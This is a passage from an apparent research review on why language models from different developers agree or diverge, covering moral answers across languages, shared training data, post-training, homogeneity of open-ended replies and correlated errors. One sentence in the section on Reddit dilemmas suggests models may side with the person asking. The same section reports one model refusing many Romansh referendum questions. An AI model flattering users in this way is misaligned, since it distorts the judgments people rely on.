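The models' preferences clearly varied between languages. The standard deviation, apparently in percentage points, ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. Some of this variation is probably due to wording, since two Llama models gave the same answer only 81% of the time when a question was paraphrased in the same language.

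Most models were no further from people's choices in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment of 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality", but a model could fail to understand the dilemma in a rare language and still score well on this measure. If people save the younger person 60% of the time, a model that can't read the question and picks at random will be 10 points away from them, while a model that always saves the younger person will be 40 points away. GPT-4o-mini was among the least human-like models because it nearly always chose the same side.

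### Model answers and national attitudes

If a model picks up a culture's values along with its language, its answers in that language should resemble the speakers' own. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this with one model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*. They asked it 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the languages of the national questionnaires, ten times each. The answers rate how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They then compared the model's answers with those of each country's population.

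The answers did vary with language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The pattern also depended on the subject:

- **Cheating the public:** The model condemned tax evasion, bribery, fare-dodging and benefit fraud in nearly every language, more strictly than people do.
- **Private life:** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, countries differ widely, while the model stayed near the views typical of rich Western ones.
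- **Public order:** On suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, the model was more permissive than people outside the West, with no consistent lean in Western countries.
- **Political violence:** People in all the countries largely reject it, but the model's answers varied more than theirs and were often near the middle of the scale.

Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than non-Western populations on private life, but they seem to have misread a minus sign. They subtract the model's score from the population's, so the mostly negative differences mean the model was more permissive.

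Political violence is the most informative case, although it is a single question. Populations hardly differ on it, so the model's variation between languages can't accurately reflect cultural differences. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how violent an act the phrase brings to mind. Populations do differ on private life, but those differences largely disappeared from the model's answers.

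### Does the language or the model matter more?

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that the choice of model affects moral, social and political judgments more than the choice of language does. One model's answers in two languages were closer to each other than two models' answers in the same language. After removing what the models had in common, the researchers could recognise a model in other languages from its pattern of answers in 39 of 48 combinations of model and language.

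Older and smaller models gave a different result. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo complete a questionnaire on six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity, 100 times in each of eight languages. Both language and model had significant effects on all six. The published test statistics imply that language accounted for more of the variation than the model did for each concern, so answers typically differed more between languages for the same model than between models in the same language.

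Models' votes on Swiss referendum questions, which are politically contested and sometimes moral, suggest why the two studies differ. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 of these questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with few speakers. The last column below shows the consistency expected if a model kept its share of yes votes in each language but distributed them randomly across the questions.

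| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Yes votes in German | Yes votes in Romansh | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 46% | 13% |
| Claude | 94% | 50% | 48% | 13% |
| Qwen | 83% | 45% | 46% | 12% |
| Grok | 83% | 6% | 13% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 81% | 54% | 58% | 14% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 54% | 12% |
| Llama | 58% | 65% | 58% | 20% |
| Mistral | 50% | 17% | 82% | 9% |

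GPT-5.4 and Claude hardly changed their votes between languages, while Mistral and Llama changed about half of theirs. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, which makes its change look larger than it was. Qwen and Grok were equally consistent, but Grok's consistency comes largely from voting no on nearly everything. In German, Grok and GPT-5.4 could have matched on at most 58% of votes, given how often each voted yes. For those two, the model clearly matters more than the language, while for Mistral the language may well matter more.

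On some tasks, even leading models are more accurate in some languages than in others. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) scores models' judgments about values for accuracy. GPT-5.2's scores in its best and worst languages were 26 points apart, while Claude Opus 4.6's were less than 12 points apart.

### Open-ended answers in 13 languages

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured cross-model agreement on open-ended chat prompts, which usually have no single right answer. They drew 50 replies from each of 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages. Volunteers had written about three replies to each prompt. The researchers converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

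Replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for replies from two different people. Two replies from the same model averaged 0.857, so switching models adds some variety, though less than switching people. Models' replies were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave replies that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two tiny models that wrote incoherently outside English.

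Model replies were about four times as long as human ones, which could inflate their similarity. Shortening the replies hardly changed the gap in similarity between one model's repeated replies and different people's replies. Davey and colleagues didn't repeat that check for pairs of models, so the 0.750 figure is less reliable.

The better a model could translate into a language, the more similar its replies in that language were to one another, compared with people's replies. This gap in similarity averaged 0.20 and was about 0.04 wider for each standard deviation increase in translation skill. The amount of text available in the language, measured by the size of its Wikipedia, didn't predict the gap after controlling for translation skill. Poor command of a language therefore seems to make replies more varied as well as factual answers less accurate. The study can't compare facts with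 morals because it didn't sort the prompts by subject, and it can't measure consistency across languages because each language had its own prompts.

### What a changed answer means

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in English and Sydney in Korean, one of the answers is wrong. Consistency is therefore desirable for facts, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy. But some correct answers depend on where the person asking lives, such as the number for an ambulance. Medicine is a less obvious case. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 54% of medical professionals wanted a model to give consistent answers across languages, and the rest wanted it to adapt them. In the United States, 57% preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Models role-playing as medical professionals chose consistency 84% of the time.

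A moral answer that changes with the language is harder to interpret than a factual one, and philosophers would disagree about it even with perfect data. A model might answer that euthanasia is acceptable when asked in Dutch and wrong when asked in Polish. If moral truths are the same everywhere, one of those answers is false, just as one would be if the model named Canberra as Australia's capital in only one of the languages. If what is right depends on a community's norms, both answers could be correct. The answers might also describe what Dutch and Polish speakers tend to think, in which case they don't conflict.

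A model's answers may differ between languages simply because it understood one version less well or because the translation changed the question, so these explanations have to be ruled out first. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked the second by paraphrasing a political questionnaire within each language. Differences between French and English answers largely remained after paraphrasing, while those between Spanish and English depended more on the wording.

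"Yes" can mean different things in different languages when it answers a negative question. An English speaker who answers "yes" to "Isn't it wrong to lie?" usually means that lying is wrong. In Japanese, "yes" can instead affirm the negative statement, that lying is not wrong. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* found that the meaning of a model's "yes" to such a question depends on the question's construction, the language and the model. A researcher who only counts yeses could therefore record a moral disagreement between two languages, or between two models in one language, when the judgments are the same.

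## Does shared training explain the agreement?

Rival developers pretrain on many of the same web pages, use similar post-training methods, and sometimes train on text that other companies' models wrote. Shared training is therefore the obvious explanation for agreement between model families. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but mostly with very small models, creative writing or factual claims, and almost never with moral questions.

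### The same sources

Several developers list Common Crawl and Wikipedia among their training data. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba among the models trained on parts of Common Crawl, and GPT, Llama and PaLM among those trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. Common Crawl also appears in the training data summaries for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which European rules now require.

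Two developers can use the same archive and still have little text in common. If each keeps a tenth of the pages, they could keep the same tenth or entirely different pages. If they chose at random, about 10% of each developer's pages would also be in the other's corpus. Developers filter for well-written and informative pages, so the true figure is probably much higher. Measuring it would require both lists of pages and the number of times each model trained on each page, and the developers of closed models publish neither.

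Page overlap isn't quite the right measure of shared training. Two models could learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia from corpora with no page in common, because the fact appears on thousands of websites.

### Varying the overlap on purpose

Retraining GPT and Claude with different amounts of shared text is impractical, so Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models instead. The two models in each pair learned from datasets of equal size that shared a proportion α of their examples, and α was raised from 0 to 1. Most of the models handled images, but some were small language models trained on either Shakespeare or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For the language models, the researchers split the text into 80 blocks and assigned blocks to each model.

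They then compared the models' internal representations, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, K(i, j) is the similarity between its representations of test inputs i and j, after centring. Then

CKA = Σ K₁(i, j)K₂(i, j) / √(Σ K₁(i, j)² × Σ K₂(i, j)²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of similarities. It is 1 when the tables are proportional, meaning that both models treat the same inputs as alike.

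CKA rose steadily with overlap for almost every kind of model, including the language models. It rose even on Wikipedia articles, which neither language model had trained on. The experiment may understate the effect of shared text, because even models with zero overlap learned from the same source. For example, two models trained on different blocks of Shakespeare both learn Shakespeare's English. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained pairs of language models on up to three collections of text each, and similarity rose with the number of collections the pair shared.

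A shared task may matter as well as shared data. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers on identical pictures with different labels, for example the shape for one classifier and the digit for the other. The more the labels had in common, the more alike the classifiers' representations became. Mutual information with CKA, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, was 0.36 for data overlap, 0.57 for task overlap, and 0.75 when both varied together. The higher figure for task overlap is only weak evidence that the task matters more than the data, because it comes from one image network on one dataset, while the 0.36 is an average over several kinds of model. In any case, language models all have the same pretraining task, which is to predict the next token.

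The models in these experiments were far smaller than chatbots, and the two models in each pair had the same architecture. Li and colleagues also didn't count how often two models gave the same answer. Their results make it plausible that shared text produces agreement on facts or morals, but they don't show how much.

### Models trained only on old text

A stronger test would compare a current model with one that has never seen the web. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The paper argues that modern models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. A model trained on different sources could help show which of their habits come from the web.

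*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces such models, trained on Polish from before 1918, and describes two other projects. Ranke-4B is a set of models with 4 billion parameters and cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters and was trained only on English written before 1913.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests factual recall with questions about 2,344 historical events, asking whether the model has heard of an event, what it was and when it happened. Some of the events took place after the model's training cut-off, and a correct answer about one of these shows that modern text has leaked into the training data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped to select the questions and scored the answers, so the test favours events that modern models know. This would tend to exaggerate any agreement between the old model and a new one.

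*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when the researchers scored the probabilities they gave to possible answers. Commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers.

Both tests concern facts and period style. To test agreement, researchers could ask the same questions of a model trained only on old text and a recent one. A model with a cut-off of 1913 should give the same answer as GPT for 17 × 24, which is 408, if it can multiply, but it should place Australia's parliament in Melbourne, where it sat until 1927. Moral questions would be more interesting, and could cover both torturing a child for fun and compulsory sterilisation, which many respectable authors defended in the 1920s.

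The models needed for this test already exist. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, includes a counterpart trained on modern text with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. If the two models disagreed about sterilisation, the training text would be the likely cause. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because modern corpora also contain many old books. The comparison should use the base versions, because the chat version of talkie could reflect modern preferences. It was trained on etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but talkie-lm also used a language model to judge its replies during training.

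### What each stage of post-training adds

The Allen Institute for AI trained the OLMo 3 models from scratch and built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. It released copies of both after each stage of post-training, so anyone can compare them. In these stages, the institute trained the models first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program had checked.

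Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, drew 50 replies from each copy to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar each copy's replies to the same prompt were. After training on example answers, the average cosine similarity was already above 0.7 on most prompts, and the later stages raised it only a little. The ranking of prompts by similarity also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

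However, this is repetition within one model. Two models can each be completely repetitive and never agree, for example if one always compares time to a river and the other always compares it to a thief.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured the distance between different models' replies in the same two sets, and here preference training mattered much more. The average distance was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after training on checked answers. Preference training thus reduced the remaining distance by about a third. However, the models became more distinct over the later stages in how they opened and closed replies and used headings. The same institute built both sets of models and may have used similar preference data for both, so models from competing companies might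 converge less.

Neither result shows how much similarity the base models already had, because a base model only continues text and its output is hard to compare with an assistant's. Fortier and colleagues looked for this similarity by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on only 950 ordinary example answers and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they later tested. For each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the trained model used one comparison more often than any other. The examples had taught it only the format, so these comparisons probably came from pretraining.

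Next they added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of replies. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12% of replies. Adding a kind of food metaphor that the model never produced by itself, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, and 48% of replies still compared time to a river.

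Fortier and colleagues conclude that training on example answers can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own results don't support the claim that it can't introduce convergence, because the model learned the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times. Seven examples in about a thousand is a small share, and companies' sets of example answers can run to millions. The experiment does show that a weak hint won't override what a model learned in pretraining.

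They also prompted three base models directly. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time"), the models' comparisons varied, and Llama's ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded that opening, as if an assistant were speaking, the comparisons became much more repetitive. The table gives each model's most common comparison under that second prompt.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
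|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

On the topic of time, OLMo and Qwen would match in at least 65% of cases (0.85 × 0.76), while Llama and OLMo could match in at most 24%. On doubt and on language, all three models had the same most common answer. The models come from different developers and had not been post-trained, so some agreement between families exists before post-training. Parikh's one-word prompts give similar evidence, since OLMo's base model already leaned towards the popular answers.

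The agreement doesn't have to come from human writing, though. A phrase like "Sure! Happy to help." may lead a base model to imitate chatbot transcripts from its pretraining text. Qwen3 needed less guidance than the others to become repetitive, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have included more assistant-style writing. The prompt can also affect the result. When Fortier and colleagues gave the models nature-themed examples to imitate, more of the metaphors involved mist, seeds and fog.

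### The Artificial Hivemind

Much of this research responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. When two different models answered the same prompt, their replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the wording was identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shared data pipelines or contamination with text from other models, but they couldn't determine it because developers keep their training details private.

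Whether 0.71 to 0.82 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between replies to different prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that sensible replies to the same prompt will be much more alike than that, because they share a topic, language and format. Using the original study's data, they picked out pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so two models can score 0.71 without sharing any ideas. In one version of the Hivemind paper, Jiang and colleagues accept the point and call the comparison with other prompts "not a matched baseline".

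Schaeffer and colleagues report that an effect remains under their stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-prompt pairs in the original study. But the 61% comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of how much a single model repeats itself, so it is evidence of repetition within models. Under the stricter baseline, the case for agreement between models is weaker than the ratio of these percentages suggests.

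The metaphors are better evidence of agreement between models. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of replies about time, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. Of 750 replies from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% included a river and 13.6% a weaver. Of 2,150 replies from 43 of the models Jiang and colleagues had studied, 90.2% included a river and 3.3% involved weaving.

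The description of two clusters was wrong, but the models agree even more than it implied. Two replies drawn at random from the original study's 2,150 would both include a river about 81% of the time. The prompt was favourable to the original argument, since replies about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

They also point out that Jiang and colleagues never measured how varied people's replies would be. Comparing time to a river is an ancient metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them. Davey and colleagues' study in 13 languages, described earlier, did collect replies from volunteers, and two models' replies were more alike than two people's (0.750 against 0.657). Models probably converge more than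 people in open-ended writing, but by much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 implies.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. All these figures come from converting each whole reply into one list of numbers. Qiu and colleagues found that matching replies sentence by sentence correlated better with people's judgments of whether two replies meant the same thing (0.61, compared with 0.42 for the whole-reply measure). Across five model families from 2024 to 2026, the distance between different models' replies fell by 10% on the whole-reply measure but rose by 9.6% on the sentence measure. Newer models may be writing about the same things in general while differing more in the details.

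A metaphor can't be correct, so none of this measures agreement on facts. The preferences also depend partly on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for something startling or unlike other models' answers, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, whereas a request like that shouldn't change a model's answer to 17 × 24.

### Training on other models' text

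Training a model on text from another developer's model also makes the two less independent. In one public case, Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. In another, DeepSeek released versions of Qwen and Llama models in 2025 that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. Such a model belongs partly to two families, so a study of agreement between families has to assign it arbitrarily to one of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote TinyStories, the children's stories used in Li and colleagues' experiment.

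Other transfers are harder to trace. People post chatbots' answers on websites that later models train on. A developer who pays people to write example answers may receive a chatbot's answers instead, which Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened with their crowdsourced replies. A model trained with another company's model as a judge can pick up the judge's preferences without copying any of its text.

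Fortier and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on another model's text inherited and amplified its lack of variety. Their own experiment is a small example, because they added metaphors written by Claude to Llama's training data. Claude's text had the most effect where it matched Llama's existing preferences. If that holds generally, a little text from another model would strengthen preferences the two models already share, but passing on an unusual preference would take more. Facts could behave differently, since a student model may have no existing preference among answers about an obscure date and may adopt its teacher's answer.

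Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the agreement between today's leading families arises in this way.

### What a different family is worth

Research on factual claims gives a better idea of how much independence a second developer provides. The table applies the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, given earlier, to the false claims that two models both accept, and shows each of the formula's two terms as a share of all false claims.

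| | Overlap from error rates alone | Extra overlap from correlated errors | Both models accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes of internal activity | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Probes, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Probes, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

The probes are the simple classifiers mentioned earlier. The last two rows cover only the three families with more than one model, so the same models appear in both.

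Probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers almost entirely because they were more accurate. Choosing a second model from a different family reduced the correlated part of the shared errors by about one percentage point, a small change given that this part ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The reduction was not statistically significant when the two models were similar in size. With another kind of probe, the correlated part fell only from 4.6% to 4.3%, and the share of false claims that both models accepted stayed at 8.4%.

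About two-fifths of the overlap between families still comes from correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues think these errors probably concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. But many web pages repeat popular misconceptions, so shared text could still be a cause. The claims in the study came from five datasets covering plain facts, misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews.

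Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether a model from a different family could catch another model's mistakes. They gave models 300 real claims, each with a fixed set of evidence passages, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient to decide. In one procedure, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed quotations and an auditor decided what each one showed. On claims that the Qwen model had misjudged when working alone, 24 of the procedure's 52 verdicts were wrong with a Qwen auditor, compared with 32 of 59 with an auditor from Google's Gemma family. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that changing family helped.

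When the models judged the claims alone, the resemblance between families was even clearer. Pavlíček and colleagues measured error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each verdict was right or wrong. It was 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and Gemma, and the two gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both missed. It was only 0.52 between the larger Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

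Shared false beliefs can't easily explain this, because every model was given the evidence. The larger Qwen model and Gemma both tended to answer that there was not enough information. They did so for a claim that a court had jailed two named men for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller Qwen model answered "supported", which matched the answer key. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so some of these shared mistakes may come from the two models following the instructions more literally than the human annotators did.

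### The untested case of moral questions

None of these experiments includes results for moral questions, and the only mathematics is in simple statements, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. The training stage that rewards models for checked answers should matter most for mathematics, because it pushes every model towards the same correct results. In open-ended writing, that stage changed the distance between models less than any other stage did.

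There are two main explanations for agreement on morals, both untested. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text made capable models' utilities more alike. Scherrer and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 had similar leanings on ambiguous scenarios, such as refusing to help a dying mother end her life, and suspected that preference training was the cause. The results for writing offer some support for both explanations. Base models from three developers already shared some favourites, and preference training then brought two sets of models closer together. Pretraining might likewise give models a range of moral views, and post-training at several companies might then select the same cautious ones.

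Researchers could test this with models that anyone can download. They could give Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after every training stage, and to base models from other developers, and compare the probabilities that each model gives to the two actions. If base models from different developers already favored the same actions, preference training couldn't be the whole cause of the agreement. If they didn't, researchers would have to measure how well each base model agreed with itself before concluding that post-training had created the agreement, because inconsistency within a model can hide real agreement between models. The one base model that Ajayi and colleagues tested had the least consistent preferences in their table.

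## Does the subject itself produce agreement?

Two calculators with different circuits agree on 17 × 24 because it has only one correct answer. Language models might agree for the same reason. As models improve at a subject, they find the correct answer more often, so they also agree more often, even if they trained on different text. By this reasoning, capable models should also agree on moral questions, provided those questions have correct answers that models can find.

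Agreement between models may depend more on whether answers can be checked than on whether they are true. Developers can automatically reward correct sums but not correct moral verdicts, so training would push every company's models towards the same answers in mathematics and leave them free to differ elsewhere.

Models may instead agree because they repeat what people mostly write. Under this consensus explanation, models differ on subjects where texts differ, but they agree that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that torturing a child for fun is wrong, because nearly all texts on those subjects agree.

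All three explanations predict near-unanimity on school arithmetic, so agreement there can't decide between them. Elsewhere their predictions differ:

| | Truth | Checking | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Scatter | Scatter in fields with checked answers | Match where a mistake is popular |
| Contested facts | Agreement rises with ability | Low agreement | Low agreement |
| Settled moral questions | High agreement, if there are moral truths that models can find | Low agreement | High agreement |
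| Contested moral questions | Agreement rises with ability, on the same condition | Low agreement | Low agreement |

None of the three explanations can account for all of the agreement. Leading models gave matching answers to 91% of the short moral questions in ETHICS, though no program can check a judgment about an excuse. Models share wrong answers on exams far more often than chance would produce, which truth can't explain. Consensus can't explain how Claude found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier, if Anthropic's dates are right and nobody had yet published one. Each explanation could still account for part of the agreement, and for more of it in some subjects than in others.

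### When models agree, are they right?

If truth draws models together, their agreement should be good evidence that they are right. Let R be the share of questions that every model gets right, and W the share on which they all give the same wrong answer. Then

P(right, given that all agree) = R/(R + W)

For the four models that Liu tested, this is 98.5% on GSM8K's school mathematics but only 70% on MMLU-Pro's general knowledge. According to Liu, the correct answer wins because models share it while their wrong answers differ, but correlated errors can give a wrong answer a majority. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes the same condition for forecasts, where averaging cancels errors only to the extent that the forecasters' errors are independent.

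Some of the advantage of mathematics comes from the format, because unrelated mistakes seldom match when models write their own answers. In any subject, a unanimous written answer is therefore better evidence than a unanimous choice from a short list.

Agreement among one model's answers can also be weak evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students collected 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, which is now old, sampling 50 for each question they tried. The correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME's mathematics problems than on GPQA's science questions for every combination of model and prompting method. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.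 GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. Ding suggests that post-training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, but did not test this.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
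| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The last column accounts for each model's preferences among the four letters. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, chose option D only about 16% of the time, even when the options were in random order. The excess is not statistically significant for Opus.

GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave matching answers to between 48% and 63% of the questions (22 to 29). Between 6 and 10 of these matches were shared mistakes, so between a fifth and 45% of the matching answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time overall, so its answers were more likely to be right when they matched Claude's, but still not reliable. A few of the answer keys may also have been wrong.

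Models can also agree with each other more than with experts. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classified why each student had gone wrong. The categories included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, and too little information to tell. Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was 0.77, while their kappas with the experts' agreed labels were 0.52 to 0.60.

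The two experts also had trouble with the task, disagreeing on 29 of the 100 excerpts (kappa 0.59) before they discussed their answers. Each model therefore agreed with the final labels about as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. The procedure helped the models agree among themselves, because the researchers gave all three the same 17 worked examples and took the majority label from three runs of each model, which removes some random variation.

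The models leaned the same way, finding conceptual gaps too readily, and Cohn and colleagues warn that models may diagnose a problem when an excerpt contains no evidence for one. The models' agreement therefore probably reflects a shared habit, not something the experts missed. A stronger Gemini model with maximum reasoning did no better, with a kappa of 0.59. The experts could conceivably still be wrong, since in Bradley's exam data, when nearly every model chose the same "wrong" option, the test was usually at fault.

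### Where people agree and where they divide

If models repeat human consensus, they should match people where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum described earlier. Each dilemma had about 32 verdicts from commenters, who judged the writer's conduct acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only the posts that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then collected as many verdicts from each of ten older models as commenters had given.

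For each dilemma they measured

Δ = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's verdicts that were "acceptable"|

If 60% of commenters' verdicts and 95% of a model's verdicts were "acceptable", Δ would be 0.35. The models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when at least 90% of commenters agreed with each other. When commenters were almost evenly split, Δ rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a council that pooled verdicts from all ten models.

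A model that always gave the majority's verdict would show the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily a failure on hard cases. Such a model's distance from people (Δ) would be 0.05 when 95% of them agreed and 0.45 when 55% did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a preprint by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), reports that its dilemmas were spread almost evenly from 50% to 100% consensus. With that spread, the model's average Δ would be about 0.25, which is also the average for the best individual models. Much of the gap could therefore arise because a model tends to repeat one verdict where people are split between two, and not because models hold unusual moral views.

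The council's score also roughly shows how much the models agreed with one another. If each of the ten models had picked a side at random on the evenly split dilemmas, their choices would largely have cancelled out, and the council would have been only about 0.15 away from people. It was 0.30 away, so the models must often have picked the same side. According to the preprint, that side was usually "acceptable".

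The simple consensus explanation doesn't predict this, because there was no consensus on these dilemmas for the models to repeat. The models may have learned to side with the person asking, although the rewriting was supposed to reduce this tendency. Madur's five models likewise agreed on nearly all the policy dilemmas.

The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. Their ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. The two lists shared nine values, but autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values sampled from people's explanations, alignment with people improved by 64%. The models can therefore produce a wider range of verdicts than they do by default.

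Legal cases that divided judges gave a similar result. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) had three models decide which party should win. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 sided with the actual winner slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. All three agreed with each other more than with the courts. If two models were each right half the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other only half the time. The extra agreement must come from something other than the courts' answer, and the study suggests that the models were trained on similar legal texts with similar methods.

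### Do better models converge on morals?

The truth explanation predicts that more capable models will agree more about morals, if there are moral truths to find. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models ranked outcomes more alike. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that more capable models differed more from one another, and from a representative sample of people, in the moral foundations they relied on. The study used a survey based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

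*Analyzing Moral Foundation Priorities in Large Language Models with a Multi-Framework Approach* (Coleman et al., 2025) reports that all six models tested gave high priority to care and preventing harm. Both results could be right, because models could agree that care matters a great deal while differing more and more about, say, loyalty and sanctity. Growing differences of any kind are still difficult to reconcile with the truth explanation.

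Rising agreement wouldn't prove it either, because larger models can become more alike without getting closer to expert judgment. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had models compare replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B's average kappa on which reply was more coherent was 0.44 with small models, 0.48 with medium ones and 0.72 with large ones, but its kappa with human experts was about 0.21. Much of the agreement between models depended on the format. When they scored replies one at a time, OLMo's average kappa with the other models was only 0.12, partly because many models gave every reply the same score.

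### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

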